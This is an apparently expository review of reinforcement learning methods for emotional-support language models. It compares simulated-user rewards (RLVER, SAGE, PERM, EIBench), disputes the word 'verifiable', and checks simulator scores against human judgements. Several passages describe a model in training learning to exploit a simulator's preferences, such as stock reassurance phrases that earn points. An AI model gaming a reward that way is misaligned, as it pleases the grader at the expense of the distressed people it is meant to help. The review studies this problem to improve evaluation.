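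Looking ahead should help with replies whose benefit comes late, but each simulated turn adds its own errors. *EmoLLM*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, includes a small theorem about one side of this trade-off. If rewards can't exceed R and each later turn counts γ times as much as the one before, then looking only n turns ahead misjudges a reply's value by at most

γⁿ · R / (1 − γ)

With R = 1 and γ = 0.5, the maximum error falls from 1 with one simulated turn to 0.25 with three. But the theorem assumes that the simulated turns are accurate. Since they aren't, Zhang, Li and colleagues look only a few turns ahead.

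In their own training method, the supporting model predicts how its reply will change the user's needs, view of the situation and emotions. A judge model grades how plausible this prediction is, and other parts of the reward cover factual reliability and the predicted emotional course of the whole conversation. A model could therefore get a good plausibility grade by accurately predicting that its reply will hurt the user, so the other parts of the reward have to discourage such replies.

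### An imagined reaction to a single reply

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, don't simulate a conversation at all during training. A supporting model reads one message, writes a private analysis and then replies. GPT-4o-mini grades the result from several perspectives:

- resonation, which is whether the analysis correctly identifies the person's feelings, their causes and what the person needs
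- expression, which is whether the reply conveys this understanding naturally and warmly
- reception, for which GPT-4o-mini takes the seeker's side and judges whether the reply would improve their emotional state.

The reward combines the three grades using a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. Grades of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their harmonic mean is 3 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.2), or 0.4. A warm, insightful reply therefore still gets a low reward if the seeker wouldn't welcome it. A "bystander" grade also lowers the reward if the reply is repetitive, unclear or too flattering. A bystander grade of 0.6 is 0.4 short of 1, and the penalty is half of that, so the reward drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

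PERM's reward takes into account the seeker's imagined state, but nothing carries over to a next turn. Training therefore takes much less compute than in RLVER, but the reward ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. On EQBench3, PERM raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.1 to 66.6, whereas RLVER's released model scored 61.8. The best of eight attempts by the untrained model scored 61.6, almost as much as RLVER. The comparison favours PERM somewhat, since its judges grade individual replies for qualities that EQBench3 also grades, such as warmth and insight.

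Zhang, Li and colleagues also included RLFF-ESC and PERM in their test of RLVER on four types of conversation. These are the success rates, with RLVER's repeated for comparison:

| Type of conversation | RLFF-ESC | RLVER | PERM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday emotional situations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Technical support | 80.6% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Medical questions | 92.4% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
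| Comments on academic papers | 86.0% | 86.6% | 88.3% |

The order is the same in every row, but the best and worst are never more than 2.3 percentage points apart. Simulating later turns did not beat RLVER's final score here, and PERM, which simulates none, did slightly better than both. These conversations were also short, with successful ones often taking only two or three turns, so methods that reward long-term effects had little chance to show an advantage.

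## How much the score depends on the simulator

Two language models playing the same simulated user often give different rewards. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o as the simulator in SAGE, the average emotion score of the tested models rose by 18 points. This makes it hard to accept the word "verifiable" in RLVER's name, because the reward for a mathematical answer is the same whichever program compares it with the known one.

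### The dispute over "verifiable"

Wang and colleagues argue that every change in the emotion score follows from fixed reasoning steps based on the user's persona, the conversation and the user's goals. Anyone can read these steps afterwards, and the score doesn't come from a reward model, which the supporting model could learn to exploit. The researchers therefore call the scores "deterministic" and verifiable, and they kept both words when they published the work at ICLR in 2026.

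But the fixed steps only ensure that the simulator model always answers the same questions. Its answers are still judgements. Someone reading them can spot a misread reply or an ignored reaction rule, but can't tell whether a +3 should have been +8.

DeepSeek-V3 could overrate certain phrases just as a reward model does, because it is also a neural network trained on data. Its general knowledge and the separate rules for each persona may make its scores harder to exploit. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same supporting model, one with a reward model and one with the simulated user, then compare how much of each copy's gain remains when other judges score them.

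The bigger problem is that nobody can check the score against an outside fact. If a program marks a correct mathematical answer as wrong, someone can prove the mistake by working through the problem. But Li Jiajun, the vocal teacher in the persona prompt, is invented, so when the simulator model scores a reply at −5, nobody can prove that the reply actually pleased him.

*Echo-N1* (2025) treats a similar task, empathetic companionship, as a "non-verifiable" problem. Its reward adds a grade for empathy to a grade for sounding human, both from generative reward models, which are language models used as graders. Zhu, Huang and colleagues concede that the updates in EIBench "are not exact" and that the reward is noisy. These descriptions also fit RLVER's reward better than "verifiable" does. That reward is a language model's judgement with written reasons, which is useful but doesn't meet the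 standard that "verifiable" implies for mathematics and code.

### Repeatability, agreement and correctness

The argument over the word mixes up three properties that need separate tests:

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | The same simulator model gives the same reply the same score each time | Score one reply many times |
| Agreement | Different simulator models give the same reply similar scores | Swap the simulator model |
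| Correctness | The score matches how a real person in that situation would react | Compare it with people's reactions |

If a simulator model gives "Everything will be fine!" +8 every time, its score is repeatable. If another model also gives it +8, the two scores agree. Both could still misrepresent how the people being simulated would feel.

Calling the scores "deterministic" implies that they are repeatable, but there is little evidence for this. At a sampling temperature of 0, a language model always picks the most probable word, so its output is nearly repeatable, although commercial services can still return different text for the same prompt. RLVER lists a temperature of 1 for the supporting model but none for the simulator model. SAGE tests robustness by swapping the simulator model, but it reports no repeat runs with the same one. Zhang and colleagues did run two other measurements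 three times each and average the results. In these, DeepSeek-V3 rated the users' inner thoughts and the quality of the dialogue.

Even small random errors in the simulator's scores could affect training. If repeated scores for the same reply had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors were independent, the final score after eight replies would have a standard deviation of 2 × √8, or about 5.7 points. In a GRPO group whose conversations would score 60, 62, 64 and 66 without these errors, they would often change which conversation gets the highest advantage.

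Averaging ten scores for each reply would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.8. Deng and colleagues similarly sampled their judge's answer ten times in 2023. In RLVER, averaging ten scores would take 11 simulator calls per reply instead of two, so a GRPO step with 128 conversations of eight replies would need 11,264 calls instead of 2,048.

Random errors probably slow training more than they misdirect it, because they partly cancel out over many conversations. They also occur outside emotional support, as the title of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggests: even verifiable rewards can contain errors. A consistent preference for the wrong kind of reply is more dangerous than random errors, because more conversations reinforce it.

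### Four simulators, one ranking

To test whether the ranking of supporting models depends on the simulator, Zhang and colleagues had four language models play the simulated users and ranked ten supporting models with each. The table gives the average score under each simulator and the rank correlations between simulators.

| Simulator model | Average score | Correlation with DeepSeek-V3 | With GPT-4o | With Gemini 2.5 |
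| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.3 | 0.92 | 0.85 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 with thinking | 63.9 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The paper's appendix gives a correlation above 0.91 for every pair, which contradicts two of these values. The main text also gives 0.84 as the minimum, so the table is more likely to be right.

The rankings are clearly similar, but a correlation of 0.84 is possible even if all ten models change rank. This would happen if the models in first and fourth place swapped, along with second and third, fifth and sixth, seventh and eighth, and ninth and tenth. The tested models also differ a lot in quality, with scores from 19.1 to 65.9 under DeepSeek-V3, which makes it easier for simulators to agree on the order.

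Zhang and colleagues checked some conversations by hand to find out why the averages differ. GPT-4o, which gave the highest average scores, rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort that didn't analyse the causes of the problem. So the simulators differ in which kinds of replies they reward as well as in how high they score overall.

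Gemini 2.5 may also give higher scores to models from its own family. Gemini2.5-Flash-Think scored 88, apparently with Gemini 2.5 simulating the users, 22 points more than with DeepSeek-V3. The average rise was 12 points, and Claude3.7-Think rose 13, to 74.3. Gemini2.5-Flash-Think's rank didn't change because it was already first among the ten models, so a rank correlation can't detect this kind of bias.

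### EIBench under two simulators

Zhu, Huang and colleagues found larger changes in rank when they scored 15 models with two simulators, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both simulators used the same user profiles and the same anchors for success and failure. The table shows six of the 15 models.

| Tested model | Score with Qwen3-Max | Rank | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
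| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | +23.0 | 1 | +24.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +21.4 | 2 | +22.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | +20.6 | 3 | +14.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | +17.9 | 7 | +19.9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +14.4 | 10 | +23.3 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +8.4 | 13 | +17.6 | 8 |

Each simulator scored its own model much higher than the other simulator did. Without these two models, the two simulators' rankings have a correlation of 0.93, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the ranking is reasonably robust. With all 15 models included, the correlation between the published ranks is only about 0.7.

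Self-preference doesn't fully explain these differences. MiniMax-M2.5 is unrelated to either simulator, yet it scored 9.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3-Max, a slightly larger gain than DeepSeek's own model had. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is a close relative of Qwen3-Max but scored two points lower with Qwen3-Max than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so any self-preference seems to apply to the simulator's own model rather than its whole family.

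A leaderboard's publisher can manage this dependence on the simulator by leaving out the model that runs it, reporting results from two simulators and treating small gaps as ties. Readers mostly want to know which models are better, and the rankings are largely the same across simulators.

### What training does with a simulator's preferences

A stable ranking of models is not enough to show that a simulator is suitable for training. GPT-4o, for example, tends to score reassuring replies highly. If existing models all reassure users about equally often, this bias raises every score and leaves the order the same, so the ranking looks reliable even though the simulator overrates some replies. But a model in training can change how often it reassures users. If a stock phrase reliably earns more points than working out what the user needs, reinforcement learning will make the phrase more common.

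A leaderboard also compares different models over many scenarios, whereas GRPO compares a few attempts by one model at the same scenario. Those attempts are often much more alike than GPT-4o-Latest and Qwen2.5-72B are. Two simulators could rank models in nearly the same order and still give the highest score to different conversations out of four similar ones.

The trained models in EIBench provide some evidence of this. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained them with Qwen3-Max as the simulator, then tested them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as well:

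| Model | Score with Qwen3-Max | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −22.4 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | +28.7 | +18.9 |

The 8B model improved by 44.8 points with the training simulator and 40.3 with the other, so about 90% of its gain carried over. The 32B model improved by 25.3 and 13.1 points, so only about half of its gain carried over. The trained 32B model scores higher than all 15 models on the original leaderboard when the simulator is Qwen3-Max, but lower than seven of them when it is DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

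Excluding the two simulators' own models, the other models on the leaderboard scored about one point higher on average with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3-Max, so a generally stricter simulator can't explain these drops. The trained models evidently learned some behaviors that Qwen3-Max scores higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro does.

For the 8B model, the drop was largest in support scenarios (9.1 points) and charm scenarios (8.2 points). Zhu, Huang and colleagues suggest that these depend more on subjective judgements of warmth and comfort than defence and repair scenarios, which involve more concrete behaviour, such as keeping to a refund policy or admitting a mistake. If they are right, RLVER trains on one of the kinds of scenario where the choice of simulator matters most.

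RLVER's gains on the Sentient Benchmark also shrank but remained large when Huang and colleagues used other models as judges. The choice of simulator seems to affect the size of the improvement much more than whether there is one.

### A stricter simulated user

Wang and colleagues also changed the simulated user's behaviour. They prohibited the stricter version from revealing its hidden intention, but had it give more details from its persona and story so that the supporting model would still get a similar amount of information.

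To compare the two versions, they gave both simulated users the same conversations from SAGE's benchmark data, each up to and including a particular reply. If the emotion score rose, they counted the reply as accepted. The standard user accepted 52.4% of replies and the stricter one 33.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also rated how openly the users expressed their emotions and needs, giving the standard version 78.6% and the stricter one 63.6%.

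The acceptance rate counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of ten, so it doesn't capture how generously each user scores. The same setup would work well for measuring repeatability, though, because researchers would only need to give one version the same conversation and reply several times.

According to Wang and colleagues, the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply doesn't address the user's goal, while the stricter user favors replies that address it explicitly. The standard emotion score therefore includes some credit for pleasant but irrelevant replies.

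It would be natural to expect the stricter user to train a better model. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each version, using PPO, and tested the results with both:

| Simulated user in training | Prompt | Score with standard users | Score with stricter users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard | No thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter | Thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
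| Stricter | No thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The models trained with standard users did better on both tests. In the test with stricter users, the best of these models scored nearly 20 points lower, but still beat its counterpart trained with stricter users by almost 15 points. The non-thinking model trained with stricter users barely improved on the untrained model's 13.3. The comparison includes no commercial models, so it doesn't show whether RLVER's model would stay as close to GPT-4o-Latest on the harder test.

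Wang and colleagues think the stricter user gave too little useful feedback while the model was still trying out different approaches. This is plausible for a starting model that mostly failed even with standard users. If nearly all of its conversations fail, PPO's critic learns to predict failure and is usually right, so the rewards give the update little information about what to change. A more lenient user gives some points for a clumsy attempt at empathy, so the model can learn to improve on it.

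The ratings of the five conversational abilities fit this explanation. The thinking model trained with stricter users improved in empathic depth and core insight, which it needed to guess what a reserved user wanted. It got worse at solution crafting, probably because most conversations never reached the point where advice would have been welcome. The model without thinking improved little or not at all in any of them.

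But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the stricter user both hides more and accepts less, and either change could make training harder. The simulator model may also differ. Wang and colleagues say they used the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 for the stricter user because it follows strict instructions more closely, which suggests that the standard user ran on another version. However, their general settings list the December version for the simulator without distinguishing between the two users.

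Bad luck in a single training run could also explain these scores, especially the 19.8. Wang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse" in the learning curve for PPO without thinking even with standard users, which suggests that the setup itself may be unstable.

Several experiments could test the explanation:

- Start training with standard users and switch to stricter ones once most conversations succeed. If a lack of early feedback was the problem, the result should beat 59.6 on the stricter test.
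- Train a stronger starting model with the stricter users from the beginning. The gap between the two kinds of training should shrink.
- Train with a user who hides its needs but scores replies leniently, and with one who is open but scores strictly. This would separate the two changes.
- Repeat each run several times and record how much the final scores vary within each batch.

Rewarding each reply might also help, as it did in EIBench, because the model could learn from a small improvement in a conversation that still fails.

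### Calibrating and combining simulators

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the differences in average score that researchers should calibrate evaluations with several simulators. The simplest way is to subtract each simulator's average, so that a score shows how much better or worse a conversation went than usual. This removes the 18 extra points that GPT-4o gives on average, but GPT-4o would still score reassuring replies too high compared with others.

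Calibration also involves the simulated user's behaviour. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues point out that simulated users often drift from their personas, contradict themselves or stop behaving as their role requires. They propose three automatic measures of consistency, which compare what the simulated user writes with its persona prompt, its other messages and its answers to questions. They also train the simulated users with reinforcement learning.

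Drift could also distort the emotion score. If an impatient character becomes patient after four messages, later replies get credit that the original persona wouldn't have given them. Keeping the character consistent would help, but it wouldn't determine whether a long reply should lower an impatient person's score by two points or eight.

Using several simulators during training could make it harder for the model to exploit the preferences of any one of them. With GRPO, all attempts at a scenario would need the same simulator, or the scores would need calibration first. Suppose four conversations are equally good, two with DeepSeek-V3 and two with GPT-4o, and each simulator gives its average score from SAGE. The DeepSeek-V3 conversations would each get a final score of 46.5 and an advantage of −1, and the GPT-4o conversations would each get 64.8 and +1. The update would favour the second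 pair only because GPT-4o scored them. Alternating simulators between scenarios avoids this without adding any calls.

Another option is to have one model play the user and a second model repeat only the emotion call. Each reply would then take three calls instead of two. Suppose GPT-4o gives a reassuring reply +6 and DeepSeek-V3 gives it −2. Their average is +2, so training would still tend to encourage the reply, though less strongly. Using the lower score would discourage it. But always using the lower score makes the simulated user stricter, and in RLVER the model learned less from a stricter user. It may therefore be better to use the average early in training and switch to the lower score once the model does reasonably well.

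Whichever simulators researchers train with, they should reserve at least one other for testing, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Adding simulators can't correct an error they all share, such as a mistake in their common reaction rules.

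## Whether the scores match how real people react

Two simulators could agree on every score and still be wrong about people. To find out, researchers need ratings from people, ideally from people with the kind of problem that the simulated users describe. These are the main tests of the emotion scores and of the models trained on them:

| What the researchers tested | Who gave the ratings | What they rated | Result |
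| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE score against a relationship questionnaire | DeepSeek-V3 | The simulated users' inner thoughts | Correlation of 0.818 |
| SAGE score against dialogue quality | DeepSeek-V3 | The conversations | Correlation of 0.788 |
| Direction of SAGE's score changes | Four annotators | 100 moments in conversations | 85.3% average agreement |
| EIBench ranking | 42 annotators playing the user | Which of two models did better | Rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 |
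| Qwen3-8B trained with RLVER's reward | Three annotators | Finished conversations with simulated users | Average rating up from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 4 |
| RLVER against two rival methods | 15 annotators | Which of three replies was best | RLVER's reply won 24.6% of the time |

None of these tests compares the emotion scores with the ratings of distressed people who had the same conversations. In the first two, a language model supplied both sides of the comparison. In the others, the annotators either judged text or played the user themselves.

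### A client questionnaire without clients

The first test uses the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of a relationship, especially in counselling. A client who fills it in rates how well a series of statements describes the counsellor. The statements cover four qualities:

- empathic understanding, which means noticing the client's feelings, including those the client only hints at
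- level of regard, which means how much respect and affection the counsellor expresses
- congruence, which means being honest, direct and sincere
- unconditionality, which means that the counsellor's regard stays the same when the client's feelings or behaviour change.

The client's own answers matter because a counsellor may think a session went well when the client felt misunderstood. The inventory covers the relationship rather than the client's distress, and the emotion score mostly reflects how much the person likes the conversation. The inventory would therefore be a sensible check on the score if real clients filled it in.

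Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 do the rating instead. Ten models talked with the simulated users, which generated inner thoughts about each reply. DeepSeek-V3 read these thoughts and rated, on a six-point scale, how well they fitted 12 statements from a short version of the inventory. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale, averaged them over three rounds and compared them with the final emotion scores, which gave the correlation of 0.818. Gemini2.5-Flash-Think, for example, had an emotion score of 65.9 and was rated 61.5 for empathic understanding and 68.8 for congruence.

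But DeepSeek-V3 also played the simulated users. In the emotion call, it writes the inner thoughts just before it chooses the change in score. The correlation therefore compares the model's score with its own reading of the text that led to that score.

Most people in some situation might hate being told that everything happens for a reason, while DeepSeek-V3 treats the phrase as comforting. The simulated user's thoughts would then describe feeling understood, the score would rise by seven points, and the rating for empathic understanding would be high. All three would be consistent with each other but not with how most people react. Averaging three rounds of ratings reduces random noise but can't remove an error like this.

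The test does show that the scores are at least consistent with the simulated user's written thoughts, because the correlation would have been low if the two had little to do with each other. So reading those thoughts is probably a useful way to find out why a score fell.

Ratings of congruence, or how genuine the supporter seems, are one example of what only real clients could add. A client who realised that a supporting model had made up a story about its own life might rate it as insincere, but a simulated user may accept the story.

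For the second test, DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations themselves on three criteria written by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro: how natural the conversation felt, how attentive the supporting model was, and how deep a connection it created. These ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with the emotion score. This is slightly better evidence than the first test, because the ratings cover the supporting model's replies.

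However, the conversations also include the simulated user's messages, whose tone depends on the emotion score. A judge who sees the user say goodbye in a bad mood is unlikely to see a deep connection. To avoid this, the researchers could have hidden the user's later messages or had people rate only the supporting model's replies.

It is also unclear how precise the two correlations are. Zhang and colleagues present the results for each model. If they calculated the correlations from ten model averages, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.39 to 0.96 for the inventory and from about 0.31 to 0.95 for dialogue quality. If they used individual conversations, the intervals would be much narrower.

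In RLVER, Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite the correlations as validation of the score's "psychological fidelity" and write that the score correlates strongly with established psychological instruments. That wording suggests that people filled in the questionnaire.

### Four people looking on

Zhang and colleagues also gave four human annotators the same information that the simulator model had at 100 randomly chosen points in the conversations. The annotators first decided whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. They then read the simulator's inner thoughts and predicted change, and judged whether these were reasonable.

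| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average agreement between the simulator and each annotator on the direction | 85.3% |
| Agreement between the simulator and the majority of annotators | 90.0% |
| Average agreement between annotators on the direction | 78.5% |
| Share of judgements that called the simulator's reaction reasonable | 89.5% |
| Average agreement between annotators on reasonableness | 83.3% |

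The simulator agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with one another because it usually chose the majority's answer. When three annotators choose "up" and one chooses "down", a simulator that chooses "up" matches three of the four, but only half of the pairs of annotators agree. Given how often the annotators disagreed, no simulator could have matched more than about 89% of their individual answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the simulator matched 85.3%, which is close to that limit.

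Some of the agreement would occur by chance, though, and the amount depends on how often the score goes up. Suppose 80% of the changes are rises. Two raters who choose "up" 80% of the time without reading anything would both choose "up" in 64% of cases and both choose "down" in 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. The usual correction measures how far the observed agreement gets from chance to perfection:

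(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.853 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.54

Here 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with one another would be only 0.33.

The reported results don't include the share of rises, but another experiment provides some evidence. When Wang and colleagues replayed conversations from SAGE's benchmark data, the standard simulated user's score rose after 52.4% of replies. At that share, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the corrected figures would be 0.71 for the simulator and 0.57 for the annotators. The two experiments used different samples, but the true values may well be closer to these than to the figures for 80%, so the result probably reflects real agreement.

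The agreement is between the simulator model and annotators who imagined how an invented person would feel, rather than talking about problems of their own. The annotators also worked from the same information as the model, including the reaction rules, so both could apply a mistaken rule in the same way. The study is a decent test of how well DeepSeek-V3 applies that information, but a much weaker test of whether the information matches how real people react.

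The annotators also judged only the direction of the change, while RLVER's reward depends on the size of the change as well. If one simulator starts at 40 and adds two points after each of eight replies, the conversation ends at 56, for a reward of 0.56. If another starts at 40 and adds seven points each time, it ends at 96, for a reward of 0.96. An annotator who chose "up" every time would agree perfectly with both simulators.

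Disagreements about direction could matter in training too. At 85.3% agreement, a typical annotator would disagree with the simulator on about one reply in a conversation of eight. If the simulator gives that reply +5 and the annotator would have given it −5, the final score is ten points higher than it would be with the annotator's rating. When GRPO compares four attempts by the same model, a ten-point difference could easily change which attempt scores highest.

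The question about reasonableness is the easiest for the simulator to do well on, because the annotators saw its answer and reasons first. A fluent explanation can make several different reactions seem plausible. To check for this, the researchers could have shown some annotators equally fluent reasons for the opposite change. If annotators had accepted most of those too, the 89.5% would be very weak evidence that the scores match how real people react.

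### People who play the user

In EIBench's human arena, Zhu, Huang and colleagues put people in the simulated user's place. An annotator reads the user's profile, including role, background, speaking style and goal. The annotator then plays this person in two chats at once, each with a different anonymous model, and picks the model that handled the scenario better. Annotators judge partly by how they felt as the user, for example whether they felt calmer or better understood, and partly by whether the model met the scenario's goal, such as keeping to a refund policy.

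The 42 annotators made 4,416 comparisons, and each of the 15 models took part in at least 450. Zhu, Huang and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings and compared this human ranking with the rankings from their two simulators, leaving out each simulator's own model. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for the Qwen3-Max simulator and 0.70 for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulator.

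| Model | Elo rating from people | Rank with people | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1616 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1606 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1593 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 1548 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1478 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1405 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1316 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

This is the strongest human evidence for any of the simulators. The annotators wrote their own messages and reacted to replies addressed to them, and there were many more comparisons than in SAGE's study.

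But much of the agreement comes from the two weakest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which everyone ranked last. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published ranks fall to about 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So the simulators are good at spotting poor models but only moderately good at ranking the better ones.

Both simulators ranked Kimi-K2.6 above Gemini-3-Flash, but human preferences put Gemini-3-Flash 128 Elo points ahead, which means people would be expected to prefer it in about 68% of direct comparisons. Zhu, Huang and colleagues looked at some of the conversations to find out why. The Gemini models often used phrases like "let's figure this out together", which put them on the user's side, while Claude spoke more like an outside helper. Kimi-K2.6 sometimes included its inner monologue in a reply, which several annotators found unnatural. These things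 apparently affected the simulators' rankings less than people's.

The arena also differs from a real conversation in ways that could affect the result. Annotators talk to two chatbots side by side, which someone who has just lost a job wouldn't usually do. An annotator playing that person can stop at any time and hasn't lost any income, so a light-hearted reply that seems pleasant in the arena might hurt someone who is actually unemployed. Only about a quarter of EIBench's test scenarios involve emotional support. In the defence scenarios, the better model may be the one that politely refuses a demand, which has little to do with comfort.

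The selection of annotators may also have increased agreement. After a trial round, Zhu, Huang and colleagues kept only people whose judgements matched experts' on more than 70% of the checked items. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove people whose reactions were sincere but unusual.

The annotators didn't rate individual replies, which is the biggest gap for training because EIBench's training method relies on score changes after each reply. The arena only produces a winner at the end. It also covers just the original 15 models, so it doesn't show whether people prefer the trained versions of Qwen3.

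People have rated models trained with RLVER's reward, but only in studies by other groups, and the annotators were not seeking help with problems of their own.

### How people and models feel about the same event

In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared how people and seven language models reacted to the same set of situations. They collected 428 situations that psychologists had used to provoke anger, anxiety, guilt and five other negative emotions. People and models filled in a mood questionnaire before and after imagining themselves in one of the situations. The researchers collected 1,266 responses from people. A later version, *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, appeared in 2024.

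The questionnaire lists ten positive feelings, such as excitement, and ten negative ones, such as fear. Respondents rate each from 1 to 5, so the positive and negative scores each run from 10 to 50. These are the averages for people and four of the models:

| | Positive score before | Change | Negative score before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28.0 | −5.1 | 13.6 | +10.4 |
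| GPT-4 | 49.8 | −27.6 | 10.0 | +22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.2 | −15.4 | 26.3 | +0.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 48.2 | −24.7 | 33.0 | +3.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 31.9 | −10.8 | 10.0 | +19.3 |

GPT-4's reactions mostly went in the right direction but were far too strong. Its positive score fell more than five times as much as people's, and its negative score rose twice as much. This is partly because GPT-4 initially reported almost the highest possible positive score and no negative feelings at all, which left its positive score more room to fall. After GPT-4 imagined the situation, its positive score was 22.2, very close to people's 22.9.

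The averages for the eight emotions also show why a correlation can be misleading. Guilt raised negative scores the most and jealousy the least, for both people and GPT-4. GPT-4's average increases were roughly twice as large as people's, but the correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.93. A simulator could therefore pass a test like SAGE's, even if the test used real people, and still give rewards of the wrong size.

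Some of the models' reactions were also the opposite of people's. In one type of situation, a person buys something and then learns that an acquaintance paid much less for it. People felt worse after imagining this, while the models reported less negative emotion than before. The researchers suggest that the models' answers expressed pleasure for the acquaintance. A simulated user with this tendency would poorly represent someone who wants to complain about a more successful colleague.

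These models are old, and they had no persona or prior reason to be upset. SAGE's simulated users have both, and their score can move by at most ten points at a time, which should prevent the most extreme overreactions. But Zhang and colleagues don't report basing the ten-point limit on measurements of people's reactions. A real person might feel much worse after one careless reply, or hardly react to eight good ones.

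The human participants weren't distressed either. Huang, Lam and colleagues recruited only people without an ongoing mental illness and had them imagine the situations. The participants' reactions are a reasonable standard for how people respond to a mildly upsetting day, but may not match those of someone who has been depressed for months.

More recent models seem to do better on simpler tasks. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compares model ratings of words and images with existing human ratings. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's very closely on most scales, with correlations of 0.9 or higher in many cases. The match was best for happiness and weaker for arousal (how calm or stirred up something makes a person feel).

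This suggests that a current simulator model can estimate fairly well what most people find sad or pleasant. That ability probably helps somewhat in scoring replies, but rating the word "funeral" is much easier than predicting how a particular widow will react when someone suggests she join a club.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, which matters more for simulated users than for word lists. Suppose five people would rate their change in mood after the same suggestion at +8, +5, 0, −2 and −6, an average of +1. A simulator that gives +1 to all five personas gets the average right but can't teach a supporting model whom to give the suggestion to. SAGE's personas and hidden intentions should create some variety, but average ratings can't show whether that variety resembles the variety among real people.

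### Simulated help-seekers and real users

Experts can also judge whether a simulated help-seeker behaves like a real one. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), experts compared a new simulator with several earlier ones on natural language, authenticity and psychological plausibility, which includes believable emotional change. They preferred the new simulator in 69.5% of the comparisons on average.

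SAGE may share a weakness with an earlier simulator, ESC-Judge, whose help-seekers tend to explain their problems at length and in good order. Real people are often unsure what their problem is. SAGE's simulated users also have a detailed account of their problem and a single hidden intention, whereas a real person may not know whether they want advice or sympathy until they receive one or the other. A supporting model trained only with users who know exactly what they want may become too quick to guess what a user wants.

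The new simulator's 69.5% win rate shows that it is more convincing than its rivals, but experts could have preferred it even if all the simulators were unrealistic. Mixing in transcripts from real help-seekers would show how close it comes to a person. If experts picked the real transcript only about half the time, the simulated conversations would be hard to tell from real ones. Even that wouldn't prove that the hidden emotion score was right, because the experts would see only the words.

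*Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) describes SimClient, a simulated client that volunteer peer supporters can practise with. A display shows the client's current emotion and how it has changed during the chat. The software derives these emotions from the intent in the client's messages, which a GPT model writes. The display may help a volunteer notice that the simulated client is getting upset, but it can't show whether a real client would be upset at that point. The study also reports misalignments between peer supporters and experts, so the results of any validation could depend on who does the rating.

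The closest thing to a test with real users comes from outside emotional support. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), crowdworkers used one of three dialogue systems to complete an assigned task, then rated their own sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The researchers kept 86 to 99 valid ratings per system. LUSTER, which combines emotion modelling with reinforcement learning, did better with these users than both a simpler version of itself and an earlier system that handles emotion in a separate module.

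This is encouraging for the general idea, because a system optimised with emotion in mind also did better with people who rated the experience themselves. But a friendly system that gets the task wrong will still annoy its users, so the task sets a fairly clear limit on what can count as good service, which emotional support lacks. Even in this simpler setting, the researchers noticed a clear difference between how people and the simulated user interacted with the systems.

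### Mood after the chat and wellbeing later

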